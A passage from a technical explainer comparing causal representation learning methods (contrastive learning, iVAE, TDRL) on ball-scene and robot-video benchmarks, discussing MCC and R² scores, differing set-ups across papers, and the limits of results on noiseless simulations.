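Training on the true factors gave an average MCC of 0.992 and an average R² of 0.989. The contrastive method thus retained nearly all the information but rarely put each factor in its own coordinate. The low MCC scores are expected because neither method is guaranteed to separate the factors.

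Li and colleagues found that replacing reconstruction with contrastive learning raised the MCC on the ball scene from 0.48 to 0.62 but barely changed R². On this scene, the training task seems to have affected how well the model separated the latent factors more than how much information it retained about them.

On the robot videos, which show a scene with 57 latent variables, the contrastive version had an MCC of only 0.36. A random rotation of 57 independent factors would have an MCC of about 0.3, because no coordinate could match any factor well. An encoder that recovered all the factors linearly but separated almost none of them might therefore score about 0.36. A warped representation could also produce this score, and only a linear R² could distinguish the two.

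The most recent results, from Sandilya and colleagues, include much higher scores for robot videos from the same benchmark. The table compares the methods that appear in more than one paper, and their scores differ widely from paper to paper. Each cell gives MCC and then R².

| Method | *CausalVerse* | Li and colleagues | Sandilya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-contrastive learning | 0.22, 0.62 | – | 0.68, 1.00 |
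| iVAE | 0.19, 0.62 | – | 0.68, 1.00 |
| TDRL | 0.24, 0.64 | 0.25, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.74 |

iVAE and TDRL are autoencoders whose latent variables follow a structured distribution. Much of the difference between the columns must come from the set-up. Sandilya and colleagues asked for 25 variables that describe the robot, not 57 for the whole scene. They trained on the internal representations of a video generator and supplied the time and the objects' positions and velocities as auxiliary information. Within their experiments, iVAE did as well as time-contrastive learning, so the high scores are not specific to contrastive training.

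They also estimated which variables influence which others at the next time step. For falling bodies, both time-contrastive learning and its generalised form recovered this graph of influences without error in every run. But they gave each method the true number of causes for every variable and first matched the learned representation to the known physical state, neither of which a user could do without access to that state.

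Sandilya and colleagues tested an intervention on a simulated two-legged robot. They raised the command for forward speed and compared the robot's response with a prediction from the learned representation, again after matching the representation to the physical state. After one second the robot's forward speed had risen by 0.046, but the predicted rise was 0.028. A model trained on the true state came closer, even though the learned representation had a nonlinear R² of 1.00.

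All the CausalVerse results come from simulations without sensor noise, which *CausalVerse* lists as a limitation. In the light tunnel, the interventional method did well on noiseless images but failed on real ones, so high scores on simulated scenes may not carry over to camera images.
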